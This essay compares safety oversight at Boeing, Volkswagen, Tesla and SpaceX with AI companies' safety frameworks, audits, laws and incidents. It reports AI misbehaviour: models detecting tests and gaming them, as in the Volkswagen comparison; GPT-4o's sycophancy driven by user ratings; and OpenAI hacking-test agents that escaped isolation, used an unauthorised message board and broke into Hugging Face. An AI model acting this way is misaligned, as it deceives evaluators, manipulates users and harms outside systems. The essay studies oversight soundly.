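A 2020 law required a panel of experts to find out whether Boeing had changed. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Boeing's safety management, as documented, matched international standards. But the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and procedures so complex and so often changed that they confused employees. Boeing had reorganised the unit that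 acts for the FAA so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and temporary layoffs. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) reported that some of the unit's members said managers had treated them differently or reassigned them. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including seven addressed to itself, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

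The panel was still working when a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX on 5 January 2024, a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2025 that the plug had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. Workers had opened it so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had made the record that would have triggered an inspection. Of the 24 people on the factory's door team, only one had ever opened such a plug, and that person was on holiday. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers as the probable cause. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with the same process.

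The inspection that might have caught the missing bolts depended on builders recording their own work. Many outside checks on AI also depend on records that the developer keeps, so poor habits inside the company can unintentionally make a check ineffective.

### Volkswagen and a test that never changed

Volkswagen's software could detect the official emissions test because the test always followed the same published sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on when these matched the test. AI models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested.

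In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The researchers expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. One of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted up to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

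Publication alone did not stop Volkswagen. For more than a year, the company gave regulators technical excuses, and it recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators had made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesels for sale without an explanation.

Volkswagen's case is weak evidence about honest builders, because its engineers knew what the software did, whereas NASA's managers believed that Columbia was safe. But a developer that repeatedly trains a model against the same test might unintentionally get a result like Volkswagen's, if the training rewards whatever passes. In either case, an evaluator can find the fault by varying the test, without first deciding whether anyone cheated.

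### Why investigations cannot measure the effect of oversight

All of these investigations started from a known failure. Finding schedule pressure in nearly every organisation that has an accident doesn't show that pressure is a powerful cause, because most organisations without accidents may work under it too. Suppose that 90% of organisations that had a rare accident were under schedule pressure. If 45% of the others were too, organisations under pressure had about 11 times the accident risk of those that weren't. If 85% of the others were, they had only 1.6 times the risk. An inquiry into one accident can, at best, help establish the 90% figure.

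Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. NASA was tracking thousands of hazards, and the foam stands out now because it destroyed Columbia. The board tried to correct for hindsight by reconstructing what engineers had believed at each decision, but investigators cannot fully set aside their knowledge of the outcome.

An inquiry also cannot divide the blame precisely. The Columbia board found faults in both NASA's culture and its structure. Those who investigated Boeing criticised both the company and its regulator. Each of these failures may have been necessary for the accident, in which case correcting any one could have prevented it. An investigator with a strong view about culture or oversight can find support for it in the same report. Investigations are most useful for showing how a good intention, such as NASA's rule that anyone could stop an operation, failed in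 practice.

### Tesla

Musk, by contrast, draws his evidence from two successful companies. His claim that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team is wrong if it means that nobody there works mainly on safety. Tesla has crash-safety engineers and a crash-test laboratory. It has also had a workers' health and safety department with its own vice-president. Musk may have meant that no separate department supervises the engineers who design the cars, which is harder to check from outside.

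Tesla's cars do protect their occupants well in crashes. In 2018 the Model 3 received five stars in every category from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. In 2022 the Model Y scored 97% for protecting adults in tests by Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe. Specialists inside the engineering teams can evidently produce excellent results.

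"The safest car" is a stronger claim. After the 2018 tests, Tesla announced that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had tested. NHTSA's lawyers objected that the agency's ratings could not be used to rank cars this way. A frontal crash test imitates a collision with a vehicle of similar weight, so its results can't be used to compare a light car with a heavy one. The best evidence for Musk's example also comes from outside bodies that choose the tests, run them and publish the scores, whether or not the manufacturer likes them.

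American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards. Unlike the FAA, which approves aircraft models before sale, NHTSA doesn't approve car models, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. Car buyers therefore rely more on manufacturers than air passengers do, and Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot, is a good test of how that reliance works.

A driver using Autopilot died in Florida in 2016 when his car hit a lorry. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that Tesla prevent drivers from using the system on roads it was not designed for. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and four years later its chair complained that Tesla had never formally replied. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable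 misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In April 2024 it began to investigate whether the recall had solved the problem, because crashes had continued.

In this case the product team was slow to remove a danger outsiders had identified, and acted when a regulator with legal powers intervened. A supporter of Tesla would answer that drivers were supposed to keep watching the road and that the software may prevent more crashes than it causes. According to Tesla's quarterly figures, its cars drove several times as far between crashes with Autopilot as the average American car. But people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

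A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of roads can matter. Suppose that every car, with or without the software, crashes once in 4 million miles on motorways and once in 500,000 miles on other roads. If 95% of the miles driven with the software are on motorways, cars using it will crash once in about 3 million miles. Ordinary drivers who do 30% of their miles on motorways will crash once in about 680,000. Cars using the software will appear more than four times as safe, although the software makes no difference. Measuring its real effect would require comparing similar cars and drivers on similar roads.

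Figures that make Tesla look bad can be equally unreliable. The car-search site iSeeCars estimated in 2024 that Tesla had the highest rate of fatal crashes per mile of any brand in the United States, twice the average. Tesla disputed the mileage estimates used, and owners' driving habits could explain part of the result.

Sometimes the dispute is about how much risk to accept. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose experimental self-driving software would, under certain conditions, roll slowly past a stop sign without stopping. This was a deliberate feature that copied what many drivers do, and Tesla knew of no crash it had caused. NHTSA considered the feature an unacceptable risk. Better engineering could not have settled that disagreement, since the software worked as its designers intended.

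### SpaceX

SpaceX is the better example for the culture view, but it too has had people whose main task is safety. Hans Koenigsmann was its vice-president for build and flight reliability until 2021, when William Gerstenmaier, who had run human spaceflight at NASA, took over. The company also set up an outside panel to advise it on crew safety. Scott Hubbard, who had sat on the Columbia board, chaired the panel.

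SpaceX builds quickly, flies, and learns from what breaks. Its first three rockets failed between 2006 and 2008. It later practised landing its Falcon 9 boosters on paid missions, after each booster had done its work for the customer, so failed landings did not harm the missions. Several boosters exploded before one landed safely in December 2015. By the end of 2025, Falcon 9 had flown more than 500 times. It had lost two missions in flight, and a third rocket had exploded on the launch pad. Its in-flight loss rate, below 0.5%, is lower than that of the space shuttle programme, in which NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

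This is strong evidence that builders can learn from frequent use, at least when they can limit the damage from a failure. It doesn't show that Falcon 9 is the safest rocket. Atlas V, which a more traditional company builds for cautious government customers, had flown more than 100 times without a complete failure. Falcon 9's record with people aboard is also much shorter. Its Dragon capsule had carried crews about 20 times by the end of 2025 without a death. The method used earlier for AI releases puts an upper bound of about 14% on the chance of losing a crew on each flight. The same rocket's hundreds of flights without a crew are good reason to think the true figure is far lower.

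SpaceX has achieved this record under close outside oversight. The FAA must license each launch or series of launches to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, but Congress has barred the agency from regulating the safety of the people aboard until 2028, except in limited circumstances. NASA oversees safety when its own astronauts fly. It required that the chance of losing a crew be no worse than 1 in 270, reviewed SpaceX's designs and tests for years, and insisted on at least seven flights of the final version of Falcon 9 before anyone boarded it. After a capsule exploded during a ground test in 2019, NASA took part in the investigation and reviewed the fix. It certified the system for regular crewed flights in November 2020.

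The loss of a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the space station in 2015 shows that an independent review can identify a builder's own decisions as a possible cause when the builder's investigation does not. SpaceX led its own investigation and concluded that a strut had probably broken because of a defect in the supplier's material. NASA's review team agreed that the strut had broken but considered other explanations equally credible, including a design error by SpaceX. The company had used an industrial-grade part in a critical place without adequate testing, and had not followed the manufacturer's advice on safety margins.

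NASA also oversaw Boeing's rival capsule, Starliner. In 2019, software errors kept Starliner from reaching the space station on its first test flight, which carried no crew. NASA's Steve Stich said the following year that the agency had concentrated on SpaceX's unfamiliar software methods and might have had too few people following Boeing's. SpaceX, which NASA trusted less, therefore received more scrutiny, and it did better. Two companies are far too few to show that the scrutiny explains the result, since SpaceX may also have had better engineers. But the example counts against the idea that outside checks must slow a fast company until it loses its advantage.

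SpaceX has sometimes treated the FAA's checks as an obstacle. In December 2020 it launched a prototype of Starship, its largest rocket, after the agency warned that weather conditions could make an explosion more dangerous to people nearby. The head of the FAA's space office wrote afterwards of "a concerning lack of operational control and process discipline". Two Starships broke up in early 2025 and dropped debris near Caribbean islands, forcing airliners to change course. Test flights pose little risk to the public only if someone keeps people out of the way, and the company that wants to launch is not the best judge of whether people are far enough away.

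The record on worker safety is worse. In November 2023, Reuters reported that it had found at least 600 previously unreported injuries at SpaceX since 2014, including crushed limbs and head injuries. Current and former employees told Reuters that the company expected workers to look after their own safety. The Texas site where SpaceX builds Starship had 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2022, compared with 0.8 for the space industry. The industry average is an imperfect comparison, because SpaceX builds and tests rockets outdoors at a pace few rivals attempt. Tesla's main factory in California also had an above-average injury rate in 2015, with 8.8 injuries per 100 workers compared with 6.7 for its industry, according to the campaign group Worksafe.

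This difference between rocket safety and worker safety is hard to explain if SpaceX simply has a good safety culture. When a rocket fails, SpaceX loses money and customers, and NASA examines the rockets that carry its astronauts. An injured worker costs SpaceX much less, and workplace inspectors rarely visit. Commercial interest and outside scrutiny are both strong for rockets and weak for worker safety, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

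## How AI companies organise safety work, and what the rules require

An American AI company can release a model without anyone's permission, whereas SpaceX needs a government licence to launch a rocket, so safety depends more on how the AI company organises its own checks.

### Who can stop a release

AI companies describe how they organise safety work mainly in their frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies and finds that executives usually make the final decision.

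Safety staff inside a product team can object to a release, but the product manager they report to can overrule them. Nvidia's framework comes closest to this arrangement. The company promises to make attention to risk part of engineers' and product managers' daily work, and to hold safety drills. It also mentions risk teams with the authority to intervene, but does not specify their roles.

At OpenAI, a central Safety Advisory Group reviews the most capable models. Staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders then decide. They can accept the remaining risk or act without the group, so the specialists closest to the test results cannot stop a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and reverse the leaders' decision, but it depends on what staff and executives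 tell it.

Anthropic gave much of this work to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy it introduced in May 2025 and replaced in February 2026, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, received the reports behind the decision but did not have to approve it. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or to challenge them, which matters because an officer who helps to approve a release is not an independent check on it.

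Some companies rely on committees. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board of four senior managers, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk. Naver, in South Korea, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee.

Internal auditors cannot stop a release, and the board decides what to do about their findings. Microsoft commits most firmly to internal audits, but its auditors might check only whether staff followed procedures, not whether the procedures reduce risk.

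### OpenAI's reorganisations

A company can rearrange its safety teams at any time, and OpenAI has closed three teams doing safety-related work since 2024. The first was Superalignment, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 and closed in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over responsibility for alignment but left for Anthropic that August.

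OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. It closed in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Its economists joined the chief economist, and the other members moved to various teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, but he did not present his departure as a protest. He wanted to publish more freely, and he thought it was hard to be impartial about a company while working there every day. That difficulty is a reason for independent review even at a company that treats its safety staff well.

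The third case is weaker evidence about safety. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the seven members of its Mission Alignment team to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". It said OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, instead described the team's purpose as making AI systems safe and trustworthy. If Platformer is right, critics overstate their case when they count this as the loss of another safety team. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, describes the closure as part of a broader effort to spread safety and mission work across research and product teams.

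The company's reason is close to the culture view, since safety research may influence a model more if its researchers work alongside the people who train the model. Critics, including Jan Leike when he left Superalignment, reply that a company that puts products first will neglect safety work wherever the staff sit. Outsiders could judge between these accounts if they knew how many people and how much computing power the safety work had before and after each move. OpenAI had evidently not abandoned safety research, as it still had dozens of AI safety staff in 2025, according to the Washington Post.

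In September 2024, OpenAI also made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management, with the power to delay a release, and Sam Altman gave up his seat on it. The company was giving its directors more formal power while moving specialists closer to the builders. Whether this made OpenAI safer depends on how well the directors can find things out without a specialist team of their own.

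### Rating the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They drew up 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs these decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. On each criterion, a company scores 0% if its framework does not address the subject, 50% if it addresses it moderately well and 100% if its treatment could not be improved. A promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

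Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best promise made by any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and the best combined score was largest in governance, at 20% compared with 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow committees and auditors from older industries, but that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

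Six companies' scores for governance, and for four of the arrangements it covers, were as follows:

| Company | Governance overall | Responsible officer | Board committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
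| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit, but the reviewers it promised would check whether staff had followed procedures, not whether the procedures worked. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

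These scores rate documents rather than conduct. xAI scored fairly well on speaking up (75%) because its framework protects staff who report breaches, but that score can't show whether Devin Kim's claim that xAI fired him for raising concerns is true. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A score may also understate what a company does. Google DeepMind lost marks when a new version of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", but the councils may have gone on meeting as before.

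A company could raise its score substantially just by rewriting its framework. If xAI adopted the best governance promises in the industry, its governance score would rise from 16% to 75% and its total from 16% to about 31%, close to Anthropic's, without any change to its tests or safeguards. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this, but G42 may have scored well partly because it knew what SaferAI was looking for.

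The rating can't show whether culture is enough, because its criteria include officers, committees and auditors as part of good risk management. A company with excellent habits and no committees would get a low governance score. The rating does show how little most companies have promised that an outsider could hold them to. Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to external testing of its safeguards. The final version, in August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

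### Other ratings and expert opinion

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' research, published test results and other conduct as well as their frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, its reviewers gave their highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The index has ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead because its framework was more explicit. Both rankings could be right, but the index is better evidence of how a company behaves. However, the institute campaigns for stricter rules, and poor grades help its case.

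Surveys of experts show strong support for outside checks. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 people from AI companies, universities and campaign groups about 50 proposed safety practices, and 98% agreed that leading developers should have third parties audit their models. That survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before companies let AI agents work for hours on their internal systems. In a 2024 survey, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The three they rated most highly were incident reporting, pre-release risk assessments and pre-release third-party audits.

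Both surveys record which practices experts believe would work, without showing whether they have worked. People who study AI risk are also probably more favourable to such checks than the engineers who would have to undergo them. The ratings are not independent of the surveys. Stelling and colleagues say many of their criteria match practices that Schuett's respondents supported, so a framework that follows the experts' advice will tend to score well.

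### How internal audit would work at an AI company

Internal audit is routine in banks and listed companies, but most of the 12 frameworks do not mention it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt the standard method to AI. A chief audit executive runs the process and reports to the board. Their example is the risk that criminals use a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack:

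1. The auditors learn how the company works by reading its strategy, board papers and safety framework.
2. They list the main risks and rate each by its likelihood and impact. In the example, the cyberattack scores 15, a test that fails to detect a dangerous capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by staff scores 8.
3. They trace how the attack could happen and note each point at which the company could prevent or contain it. These points include the test for hacking skill, the filter that blocks harmful answers, the monitoring of users, the response to an incident and the decision to release the model.
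4. The chief audit executive proposes which of these to examine over the coming year, and the board approves the plan. The example allows 100 days for the hacking test, 100 for the filter and 80 for the response to incidents.
5. The auditors check whether each control has a sound design and whether it works in practice. They report faults to managers and the board, agree a deadline for each repair and later confirm that someone has made it.

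In the example, the auditors find that the company deletes conversation records before investigators can use them. They recommend keeping records of suspicious sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. No test of the model would have found this fault, because it lies in the company's routines. Gomez and colleagues point out that outside evaluators mostly examine models, and that there is little evidence that anyone checks whether the organisation around the model works as its framework describes.

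Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may doubt a company's ability to audit itself impartially. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, and an auditor who comes from the safety team may end up reviewing controls they helped to design. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. But giving outsiders more access increases the risk that someone steals the model's weights or learns how to get round its safeguards. If the company withholds technical information, the auditors can offer only limited assurance and should say so.

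Model releases also outpace audits. High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, while leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, so roughly three releases could pass between audits. More frequent audits would take time from the engineers and safety staff who are supposed to fix the faults. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits of slow-changing matters such as the board's role, automated checks of things like system access, and six-to-eight-week reviews after incidents. They leave open how to divide work between internal auditors, safety teams and outside evaluators. Nobody has yet shown that the method reduces accidents at an AI company.

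The proposal also depends on the board acting on bad news. If a founder controls the board, the auditors in effect report to the founder. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which Schuett warned that it would be hard to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

### What the law requires

Most existing law leaves the choice of checks to the company. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear. A company can also reduce its risk of fines by promising less, so the law may encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues rated poorly. SB 53 supports safety culture more directly by protecting certain employees who report serious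 dangers.

The European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a stricter code of practice. Those that sign must make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for obtaining assurance that their risk management is adequate. An internal audit unit could provide this assurance, but the code does not require one. Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign any of the code.

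NPR reported around the end of September 2026 that no law yet made third-party evaluation compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, but only from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill in that form required developers to hire an auditor.

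The Great American AI Act, a bill proposed in Congress in June 2026, would have required audits of leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 23 July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, so it might displace the Illinois audits before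 they begin.

According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted the idea and welcomed the bill, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license competing organisations to verify that developers were adequately reducing catastrophic risks. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved poor. Fathom wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan to require third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill had not become law by the end of September.

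In the Gujarat trial, auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports, yet they missed or hid most violations when factories chose and paid them. If AI developers choose and pay their verifiers under this plan, competition may reward the most lenient ones, and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to stop this. A regulator might also hesitate to close a verifier down because there are so few. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations.

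### What companies have promised the White House

The one-page White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord's measures could later become part of laws or regulations. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company scored highest for internal audit in the SaferAI rating.

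For most of the companies that signed, the accord's internal team and independent board committee would be substantial changes. None of the six had scored above 25% for internal audit, and only OpenAI had clearly described a board committee in its framework. Musk signed for xAI, whose framework had scored 10% or less for internal audit, a board committee and external audit, though the company may have changed its arrangements since August 2025.

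Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord. But if xAI and the other signatories wrote its terms into their safety frameworks, California could fine them under SB 53 for not following those terms. Whether they add the terms will be an early sign of how seriously they take the accord.

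## Incidents at AI companies

An incident shows what a company's staff did about a danger, beyond the intentions stated in its frontier safety framework. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had publicly known incidents since April 2025. For each incident, the main questions are who could have stopped it, what they knew, what they decided, and who found the fault. Most of the answers come from the companies themselves, and some come from lawsuits that no court has decided.

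### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, but also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

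The fullest account of the decision to launch is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had checked the update in four ways. Automated tests measured personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model. A small number of users tried it, and OpenAI reviewed their ratings and usage.

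OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users liked it. Some staff said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no update had to pass a test for it. The company weighed the staff's concerns against the test results and user feedback and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

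OpenAI had added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so this reward probably pushed the model towards flattery. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

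A small trial can also easily miss rare harms. Suppose flattery pleases most users but leads one in 10,000 to make a dangerous decision. A trial with 5,000 users has a 61% chance of including none of these people, while 500 million users would include about 50,000 of them.

The episode supports part of the case for relying on builders, because experienced staff sensed a fault that the formal tests missed, and real use exposed it within days. But the episode also counts against the premise that customers reward safe products, since users in the trial liked the faulty version. In addition, the staff who sensed the fault could only advise. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over faults in a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, but it did not promise the testers a veto.

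An outside evaluator might have caught the fault, since *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had described ways to measure sycophancy. But OpenAI used outside testers only for frontier models and risky new features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. Under such a policy, outsiders don't test an update if the company underestimates its effects.

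### Grok's failures and xAI's repairs

At xAI, Grok's first public failures in 2025 came from its prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In February users found an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In May Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed the usual review.

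A review that one employee can bypass depends on every employee's good habits. After the second failure, xAI said it would add checks so that nobody could change the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts. Publishing them helps outside checking because anyone can now look for a suspicious instruction.

These measures did not prevent another failure on 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and removed outdated code that it said had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts. The code had been active for about 16 hours. If the company's explanation is right, either nobody had tested how the changed system would respond to extremist posts or the test had missed the problem.

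The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) points out that in May 2024 xAI had joined other developers in promising to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but his concern was reasonable, because without a report outsiders could not know which tests xAI had run or whether it had run them properly. The company published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

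Other faults soon appeared in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler joke. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. xAI adjusted the prompt and published the changes. Supporters of the culture view recommend this kind of quick, practical engineering, though here it came after release.

The most harmful failure began in December 2025, when xAI built Grok's image editor into X. Users soon had it undress women in photographs without the women's consent, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In mid-January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. xAI first limited image generation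 on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. After that, xAI blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

Whoever approved the editor could have foreseen this, because people had used similar software for years to make fake nudes from photographs. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour had announced their departures weeks earlier, as CNN reported in January 2026. A larger safety team might not have prevented the harm, because xAI had already chosen to loosen its limits on sexual material, and advisers without a veto might have objected without effect. Pressure from users, journalists and governments made the company respond.

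### The engineer's account of xAI

A lawsuit filed on 9 June 2026 gives one side's account of events inside xAI. The plaintiff, Devin Kim, now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Kim led work on the tools xAI used for post-training. He says he repeatedly warned that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful behaviour, and that he worked on re-evaluating the model's biases after the MechaHitler posts.

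Kim mainly accuses his supervisor, Jimmy Ba. According to Kim, Musk had ordered managers to set up proper safety processes, and Ba ignored him. Kim alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid an audit under European rules by misrepresenting measurements of a coding model. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when Financial Express published its report.

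Kim's claims are unproven. He is seeking damages, and the company may give a different reason for dismissing him. If he is right, even a chief executive's support for safety did not reach the engineers, because a manager between them had other priorities. A supporter of the culture view would call that a bad culture, but an engineer in that position would still need to be able to appeal to someone who did not report to the same manager.

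### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

xAI had so few safety staff that its failures can't show how much a safety department helps. OpenAI is a better test. By July 2026 it had specialist teams, a Safety Advisory Group, a board committee, a written plan for responding to incidents and automated monitors, yet its agents attacked another company.

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to learn the models' full capabilities. Agents that were supposed to stay isolated reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They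 also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that contains most of what the public knows about its staff's decisions:

- *Late May*: An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- *27 June*: A security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
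- *5 July*: The agents' activity had crashed an internal service. Responders found that agents had gained control of it, and OpenAI took it offline and repaired the flaws it had found. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.
- *7 July*: OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.
- *16 July*: Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.
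- *19 and 20 July*: A new alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, which connected its agents to the attack.

OpenAI learned nine days after the break-in began that it was responsible. Its staff had noticed the relevant behaviour more than six weeks before it, so a lack of monitoring can't be the whole explanation. The monitor worked on 27 June, and people decided to let the test run.

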